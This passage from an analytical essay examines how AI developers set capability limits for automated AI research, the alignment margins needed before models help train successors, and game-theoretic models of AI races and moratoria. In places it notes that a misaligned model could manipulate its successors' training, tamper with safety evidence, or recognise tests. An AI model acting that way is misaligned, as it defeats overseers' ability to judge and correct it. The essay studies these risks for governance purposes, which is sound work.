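Anthropic has also weakened its commitments for when a model reaches a limit. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the policy originally committed the company to pause if it could not implement adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself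 from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

### A common limit

Anterola and colleagues object that companies have set their limits ad hoc, with little justification, and often measure them with tests that outsiders cannot check. They propose a common minimum for automated research, which is progress at five times the trend for at least three months.

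OpenAI's limit is five times the usual rate of progress for "several months", and Anthropic's is twice the usual rate for a year. If "several months" means three, OpenAI's limit amounts to 15 months' worth of progress in three months, and Anthropic's to 24 months' worth in 12. By this measure, both are about 12 months ahead of trend. Anterola and colleagues chose the faster rate because a model has to be more advanced to reach it, so every company should be able to accept it.

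They then tested Mythos Preview. It gained 16 points over Opus 4.5, or about 44 points a year, which is 2.7 times the baseline of about 16. This ratio is well below their limit of five. It is above two, but under Anthropic's policy a doubling counts only if it is plausibly due to automation and progress is more than twice the fastest sustained rate the company saw without much help from AI.

A limit that every company can accept is easier to enforce but leaves less margin. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that it is also backward-looking, because a model's score reflects research done before that model could help. They call the limit conservative, meaning it is unlikely to raise a false alarm, but a late alarm is the more serious mistake for a developer worried about an unknown threshold.

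Researchers also disagree about what the limits should measure. Some would define them by risk, the likelihood and severity of harm, because capability is only a proxy for it. Raman and colleagues note that risk estimates for rare or unprecedented catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm for cyberattacks, where there are records of past incidents. They found too little evidence to do the same for biological weapons, and consider it infeasible for automated research, which has no precedent.

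*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that safety practices for advanced AI often depart from established risk management methods and may undermine them. Ordinarily, an organisation first decides what level of risk is acceptable, then analyses the risk and compares the two. Anthropic, for example, writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a limit, or which safeguards will then be enough. This is honest, given how quickly the models change, but a company that sets the criteria after seeing the results can relax them without anyone noticing.

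### A model just under its limit

A model may be just under its company's limit for automated research when it is about to help train the next model. Something close to this happened in 2026, when Anthropic's August risk report said the company's progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the unredacted report. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97.

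METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already passed the limit. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the limit, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had now met the limit, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

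A distance of 0.03 is useful only if the measurement is very precise, and it was not. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's separate estimate of a factor of about 2 for the period since October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3. The top of that range is 1.5 times the central estimate. If errors are usually that large, a company that wanted to keep the top of the range below 2 would have to act when its central estimate reached about 1.3. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, which is a reason to act even earlier.

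If a company had made the doubling a tier under the EU Code, a margin of 0.03 would be hard to defend. The next model would also probably pass the limit, and Measure 4.2 applies to risks that will foreseeably become unacceptable soon. Reaching a tier normally means adding the safeguards planned for it, so the company would not necessarily have to stop. It should add those safeguards before the current model helps train its successor.

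However, the timing of the checks leaves a gap. The Code covers a company's own use of a model and requires light evaluations throughout development. It requires the full assessment at least before the company puts the model on the market, or when something undermines an earlier assessment. If the light evaluations show nothing unusual, a model could spend months helping to build its successor before anyone fully assesses it.

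When a model reaches the limit in Anthropic's policy, the company plans to introduce much stronger security, detailed logs of AI development, systematic alignment assessments and outside review. It promises to delay development at this point only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model, and only while it believes it has a significant lead. Its newer 14-day wait on capabilities research would apply whether or not the model had reached the limit.

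None of this establishes that the model is aligned well enough to build its successor. Suppose a company sets its capability limit at 60 in the earlier chart, where T = C + k. A model with C = 59 and A = 67 is under the limit. It is 3 points above the alignment threshold if k is 5 (T = 64), but 2 points below it if k is 10 (T = 69). A larger buffer below the capability limit would help, but the company can't tell how large it has to be without knowing something about k.

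### What a rule for handover would need

Most current limits are capability ceilings. The EU Code's loss-of-control category includes AI systems that create or improve other AI systems on their own. A company's tiers for this category must refer to capabilities. They may also refer to a model's propensities, which include misalignment, but do not have to. A rule for handover would have to require alignment and raise the required level as capability rises.

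Anthropic recognises in its policy that a misaligned system used widely inside an AI company could manipulate how its successors are trained and the evidence people use to judge their safety. It recommends that, when AI research is largely automated, every leading developer make a strong argument that its models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. It says this argument should allow for the possibility that AI systems have tampered with the evidence.

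Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes an argument of this kind for its current models. It concludes that severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support this, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and alignment tests. Each claim alone supports a rating of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify more confidence than any one of them does, unless they share a weakness, as the six checks in the earlier example do. One possible weakness, listed among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

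Even if the conclusion is right, it rules out only one way a model could fall below T. A model with no hidden hostile aims could still have poor judgement, or pass on small faults that grow over several generations. Rules for handover would therefore have to cover the lineage as well as the model. The EU Code already requires a company to describe how it expects to develop a model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. Regulators could extend this requirement to include evidence on whether alignment survives when one system trains another.

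Outsiders would also need enough access to check the alignment evidence. METR based its review of acceleration on extensive private data, although *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less evidence for the corresponding review of misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". For a handover, outsiders would need to examine the alignment evidence at least as closely as the capability evidence.

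The size of the margin remains unsettled. Regulators cannot require a developer to exceed a threshold that nobody knows, but they could require it to state the highest threshold T it has allowed for and its evidence that the true value is no higher. This would fit in the report under Measure 7.2, since a company must already explain its margin there and say what would prove it wrong.

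## What too large a margin costs when developers compete

A developer who allows for a very high threshold has to spend longer raising starting alignment, and rivals may not wait. If a less careful rival hands over first, the extra margin on the slower developer's system protects nobody. Beyond some point, more margin therefore makes a catastrophe more likely, and the excess is over-margin.

### When more margin raises the total risk

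Suppose a leading developer has a 30% risk of failure if it hands over today. With *m* months of extra work, this risk falls to 0.30 × e^(−*m*/6), so six months cut it to 11%. The chance that a rival overtakes the leader and hands over first is *m*/12, and the rival's risk of failure is 50%. The total risk of catastrophe is

(1 − *m*/12) × 0.30 × e^(−*m*/6) + (*m*/12) × 0.50.

With no extra work, the total risk is 30%. After 2.5 months of extra work it is 26.1%, of which 10.4 points come from the rival. After six months it is 30.5%, slightly worse than at the start, because the rival's system now has an even chance of arriving first, even though the leader's system is much safer. The total risk is lowest at about 2.6 months, and any extra work beyond that is over-margin.

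The best amount of extra work depends heavily on how dangerous the rival is.

| Rival's risk of failure | Best amount of extra work | Total risk at that point | Total risk after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 months | 9% | 11% |
| 30% | 4.8 months | 20% | 21% |
| 50% | 2.6 months | 26% | 31% |
| 70% | 1.1 months | 29% | 41% |
| 90% | None | 30% | 51% |

Misjudging the rival's risk in either direction can raise the total risk. If the rival's risk is really 50%, a leader who believes it is 90% hands over at once, and the total risk is 30% instead of 26%. A leader who believes it is 10% works for nine months, and the total risk rises to 39%.

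Nobody knows any of the numbers in this example. The leader's risk, and how fast further work reduces it, depend on the probability distribution for T. The chance of being overtaken depends on progress that rivals may keep secret. The rival's risk depends on both T and how careful the rival is. A leader who wants to go ahead can always assume that the rival is close behind and reckless, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

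The leader in the example cares only about avoiding catastrophe. A real company would also lose money and influence by coming second, so it might stop working on alignment even sooner.

Whether a margin is too large also depends on what the rival does. If both developers did six months of extra work, the leader would keep its lead and could hand over with a risk of 11%. Six months that would be too much for one developer acting alone can therefore be useful when both do it. The value of extra work thus depends largely on whether developers can agree to slow down when none of them knows the threshold.

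### Cooperation when nobody knows the threshold

Economists have tested something similar with students. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) describes a game meant to represent climate change, though the players were not told this. They played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the game. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each member lost €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

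When the players knew the threshold was 150 chips, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In each of the other two, one person contributed far less than they had pledged. When the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, no group avoided the loss. These groups pledged about 158 chips on average and contributed 77, although contributing 200 would have guaranteed their safety and left everyone better off. When the threshold was 150 and only the size of the loss was uncertain, ranging from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it.

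The incentives explain most of this. If the threshold may lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, each additional chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each player, and the chip also pays each of them €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs €1 and gains the group €2, but the player who buys it gets only €0.20 of that gain. By contrast, if everyone knows the threshold and the group is exactly on course to reach it, a player who holds back one chip loses €15.

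Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) asked in a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, how narrow the range has to be for cooperation to hold. If the range is *w* chips wide, an expensive chip is worth 15/*w* + 0.05 euros to its buyer. This exceeds the €1 price only if *w* is below about 15.8, so cooperation should collapse above that width.

| Possible thresholds | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who contributed at least what they pledged |
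|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 18% |

The results matched the prediction well. With a range of 10 chips, the six groups that did not guarantee safety still had at least a 30% chance of being safe. With a range of 20, every group suffered the loss.

These games had a single round and a fixed amount of uncertainty, whereas real negotiators may learn more as they go. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell therefore had groups of six play ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and lost 90% of what remained if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain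 groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

Groups that knew the threshold contributed $119 on average, and groups that never received a warning contributed $101. After a warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156, the average was $109, which was not significantly higher than without a warning. A warning that narrowed the range to $108–$132 raised the average to $124. Hurlstone and colleagues found that this warning also made the loss less likely, but not reliably.

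Developers' uncertainty about T is probably wider than any of these ranges. The experiments suggest that an upper bound close to the true value of T could help developers cooperate. Small improvements in knowledge might not help, since the students behaved much the same with a range of 20 chips as with a range of 30.

The analogy is imperfect, however. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the range that players can tolerate grows with the loss. If the students had stood to lose €150 each, that range would have been about 158 chips wide, and cooperation should have survived even the widest range they faced. The loss from a failed handover could be vastly larger than what developers give up through restraint, which is a reason for hope. But the students' contributions were added together, so one player could make up for another who gave too little. With AI, one developer who hands over below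 the threshold may cause a catastrophe however careful the others are.

### Staying at a level known to be safe

Diekert reached a more hopeful result for several people who share the reservoir that seawater may ruin. If the amount they already take safely is valuable enough, no user gains by taking more while the others hold back, so they can all keep taking that amount without learning the limit. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. If the present amount is not valuable enough, the users take one step that is too large, and if the reservoir survives, they can settle at the new level.

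The step is too large because whoever takes more water keeps the immediate gain, while everyone shares the risk. The effect grows with the number of users. In the earlier example, where the limit was equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, a single user with no safe supply took 3.7. If two users share the reservoir equally but decide separately, they take 4.1 in total. Ten users take 7.0, which raises the risk of ruin to 70%, from 37% with a single user. A single user takes no more than the safe supply once it is about 3.6, but ten users stay within it only once it is about 5.1.

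The hopeful result and the discouraging experiments describe different situations. Barrett and Dannenberg's students were heading for a loss and had to pay an unknown amount to avoid it, whereas Diekert's water users are already safe and only have to refrain from taking more. AI developers resemble the water users as long as they stay at a capability level that is actually safe, though pending risk from earlier steps makes that hard to confirm. If some developer is going to hand over anyway, the developers' situation is closer to the students'.

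People may fail to stay put even when doing so is an equilibrium. Diekert mentions an experiment by Bochet and colleagues (2013) in which participants failed to settle on the cautious outcome, although they may not have been able to talk to each other.

### When firms stop and when they race

The first formal model of an AI race appeared in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In the model, each developer chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues explain in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that competition leads the developers to skimp on safety, and that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely. Because each developer chooses only once, the model cannot be used to study whether a developer would stop after seeing a rival stop.

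The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh took up that question in two separate papers, in August and September 2026. The September paper cites the August one and differs from it by allowing firms to resume development after a pause.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that improve their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Better technology raises a firm's own profits and lowers its rival's. Each advance at the frontier may also cause a disaster that ends both firms' profits, for example by crossing an unknown threshold, and this risk lasts until both firms have stopped.

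A firm with an inactive rival gains from going further as long as the percentage increase in its profits exceeds the added chance of disaster. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, and the danger eventually outweighs the gains, both stop in every equilibrium. Competing firms can still go further than a monopolist would. With one set of the paper's numbers, a monopolist would stop at about 1.9 on the technology scale, while competing firms might go as far as 3.5.

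The outcome changes if firms are slow to notice that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first then falls behind, and the danger continues because its unaware rival keeps racing. If the delay is long enough, racing forever is an equilibrium, and disaster is certain. In a numerical example, this happens when a firm takes more than 15 units of time on average to notice that its rival has stopped. With much faster detection, the firms do stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they overshoot by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

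Faster detection can also do harm when firms distrust each other. In another of the paper's examples, each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If the average delay in detecting that a rival has stopped is above 2.3 units of time, the firms can still stop together, because each would lose too much by waiting for proof. If the delay is between 0.6 and 2.3, they lose little enough by waiting that neither firm stops, and disaster is certain. If the delay is below 0.6, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will soon notice and follow.

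In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, but more slowly than a racing firm's capability. It determines a capability ceiling that rises over time, and there is no danger while both firms stay within it. If either firm exceeds the ceiling, a disaster could happen at any moment until safety knowledge catches up, even if both firms pause.

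Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of racing speed. If the danger above the ceiling has a constant rate λ, the result depends on two cutoffs.

| Danger above the ceiling | Outcome |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | The firms race and cannot sustain pacing |
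| λ between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing whatever happens is not |

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the danger is 0.3, both firms profit from racing despite the risk. If it is 0.8, both would be better off rising with the ceiling, but a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up its lead and gains very little safety. If it is 1.2, the leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. At *g* = 0.9 they are 0.1 and 0.2, so firms pace at much lower levels of danger.

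Secrecy makes pacing harder. If firms see each other's systems only after deployment, a firm can race unnoticed for as long as deployment takes. With a six-month delay and *g* = 0.5, it can build a lead equal to three months of racing before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh find that when λ is between the two cutoffs, firms can sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough.

In the September model, both firms know where the ceiling is and can follow it exactly. Developers who don't know T would have to guess. If they guess too high, they are in danger while believing they are pacing safely. If they leave a margin, they also have to agree on its size, because a firm that leaves less margin than its rival gains a lead.

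### How much competition speeds up the race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three labs, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and labs that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. Gan starts from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which a full-speed race lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe.

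In the model, three labs deciding jointly would accept a month's delay if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25%. A racing lab would require 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from the lab counting only a third of the danger its speed adds, and 7.5 from the delay lowering its chance of winning the prize. A single lab would therefore consider a month's delay that removed 3% of the hazard too large a margin, though it would be well worth taking for the three together.

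| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs follow a common rule that adds at most a year | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs choose separately, but speed does not affect the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs follow the best common rule | 69 months | 6% |

The contest for the prize accounts for 91% of the gap in risk between the first and last rows if Gan removes the contest first, but only 39% if each lab first has to count all the danger it adds. The order matters because the two causes strengthen each other, since a lab that ignores most of the danger is freer to chase the prize.

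Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and chose the strength of the contest to fit, so the speed of the race is an input to the model. The model also treats the danger as over when the period ends, and its labs ignore revenue from customers along the way. The most important assumption when the threshold is unknown is the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the exposure, and even labs acting together would not slow down.

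### Whether a shared catastrophe deters anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a catastrophe, however severe, would not stop a race if the catastrophe harms everyone equally. In his model, whichever of two players deploys advanced AI first takes the prize, but both suffer the same loss if the system turns out to be misaligned. A player who expects the rival to deploy would face that loss either way, so the loss doesn't affect the choice between going first and coming second.

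Suppose the chance of success is 80%, deployment costs 10 and a catastrophe costs each player 500. Going first is better than coming second if the prize is worth more than 12.5, because an 80% chance of winning 12.5 is worth 10, the cost of deployment. But deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by it. If a catastrophe costs 5,000, the upper limit rises to about 1,260 while the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without deterring anyone.

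Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a country's own interest. In their model, two states choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be, how far ahead one state is, how much the winner gains over the loser, and how certain the states are that superintelligence is possible. If a catastrophe is bad enough compared with losing the race, both states can prefer to pause.

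A simplified version of their game shows why the two papers disagree. Let winning be worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −*C*. Two equal states have the same chance of winning if they make the same choice, and a state that races always beats one that pauses. One state's expected results are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.5 | −0.15*C* |
| It races | 0.85 − 0.15*C* | 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

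Tan argues that if the rival races, the state faces the same 0.15*C* whatever it does, so it should race too. If the rival pauses, only racing carries the risk, and pausing is better once *C* is above about 2.3. Mutual pausing is the moratorium that Roussel and colleagues have in mind. Above that value of *C*, both mutual pausing and mutual racing are equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do.

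If the catastrophe would be large enough, pausing can be the better choice even when the rival will probably race. If *C* is 3, pausing is better only if the chance that the rival races is below 19%. The limit rises to 73% if *C* is 10 and to 97% if *C* is 100. Tan's conclusion therefore holds if players are practically certain that the rival will go ahead. As he says, his model starts with the race under way and assumes the rival will accelerate. He contrasts it with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which players choose before the race begins and can cooperate if the harm from misalignment would outweigh the advantage of being first.

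This seems to favour a moratorium, but only where each side has good reason to believe that the other will pause. Roussel and colleagues concede that there currently seems to be little room for one. They argue that the room is growing, and cite open letters and opinion polls as evidence that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful. Letters and polls are weak evidence of how governments would weigh a catastrophe against losing to a rival. In their model, racing is most tempting when the two states are nearly level. If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to catch up.

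When the threshold is unknown, each player can believe that its own system is the safer one, which gives it another reason to deploy first. Tan calls this incentive a "saviour premium". In the example with a catastrophe cost of 500, a player who thinks the rival's chance of success is 78% instead of 80% gains 10 from going first. That covers the entire cost of deployment, so the player would deploy for any prize at all. If both players think this way, at least one is wrong, but neither can prove who is wrong without knowing T.

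### Making margin cheaper

Verification can let a leader take time that it would otherwise be afraid to take. In the over-margin example, suppose inspectors establish that the rival is at least three months behind, and suppose the chance of being overtaken starts to grow only after those three months, then grows as before. The lowest total risk then falls from 26% to 18%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside companies, could shorten the time a firm can race unnoticed.

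The effect of verification also depends on what inspectors reveal. Tan warns that verification may stabilise the early part of a race but destabilise the end, because a player who learns that its rival is about to deploy may rush to release an unsafe system first. Evidence that a rival has paused usually helps more, but according to *Racing to Ruin*, even that can backfire when trust is low and each firm prefers to wait for the other.

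Liability gives a developer a reason for caution that its rival does not share. Tan proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. With the earlier numbers, a liability of 100 raises the prize at which a player deploys from 12.5 to 37.5. Eliminating the suicide region would take a liability of 1,000, twice each player's loss from a catastrophe. Tan grants that nobody could deposit that much, but thinks smaller sums would still help, especially against accidents that people survive. The certifier would also have to decide how well aligned a system must be without knowing the required threshold.

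Developers can also share the prize, so that coming second is less bad. In Tan's example, the loser would need to receive about 48% of the prize to close the region. Gan considers a more radical form of sharing, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the best common rule. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

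A developer with a longer lead is also less likely to be overtaken while it adds margin. If the chance of being overtaken in the first example grows half as fast, as *m*/24, the best amount of extra work rises from 2.6 months to 5.4, and the total risk falls to 21%. A leader can protect its lead by keeping rivals from stealing its models. Building a lead by raising capability faster is less useful, because the threshold probably rises with capability, and meeting the higher threshold takes some of the time gained.

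Common minimum standards address the problem of too large a margin most directly, because no lab loses its place when the same delay applies to all. Gan finds that when one lab adopts the common pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. A voluntary pledge would not last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

The standards would have to cover speed as well as safety work. If every lab in Gan's model has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the risk from racing falls from 75% to 54%, but the labs also raise their spending on capability research from 50% to 75%. Gan also criticizes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, for committing them to safety controls and audits without limiting how fast they develop.

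Countries have made common standards work when joining was in each member's interest. Barrett and Dannenberg cite the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries outside it, and the MARPOL treaty on oil pollution, whose tanker standards became more worthwhile as more countries adopted them. An AI agreement could similarly deny advanced chips or market access to developers who stayed out. Its members could base their limits on things they can observe, such as present capability or a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed, without agreeing on T. But if the agreement covers only one country's developers, they still have to judge how close their foreign rivals are and how careful those rivals will be.
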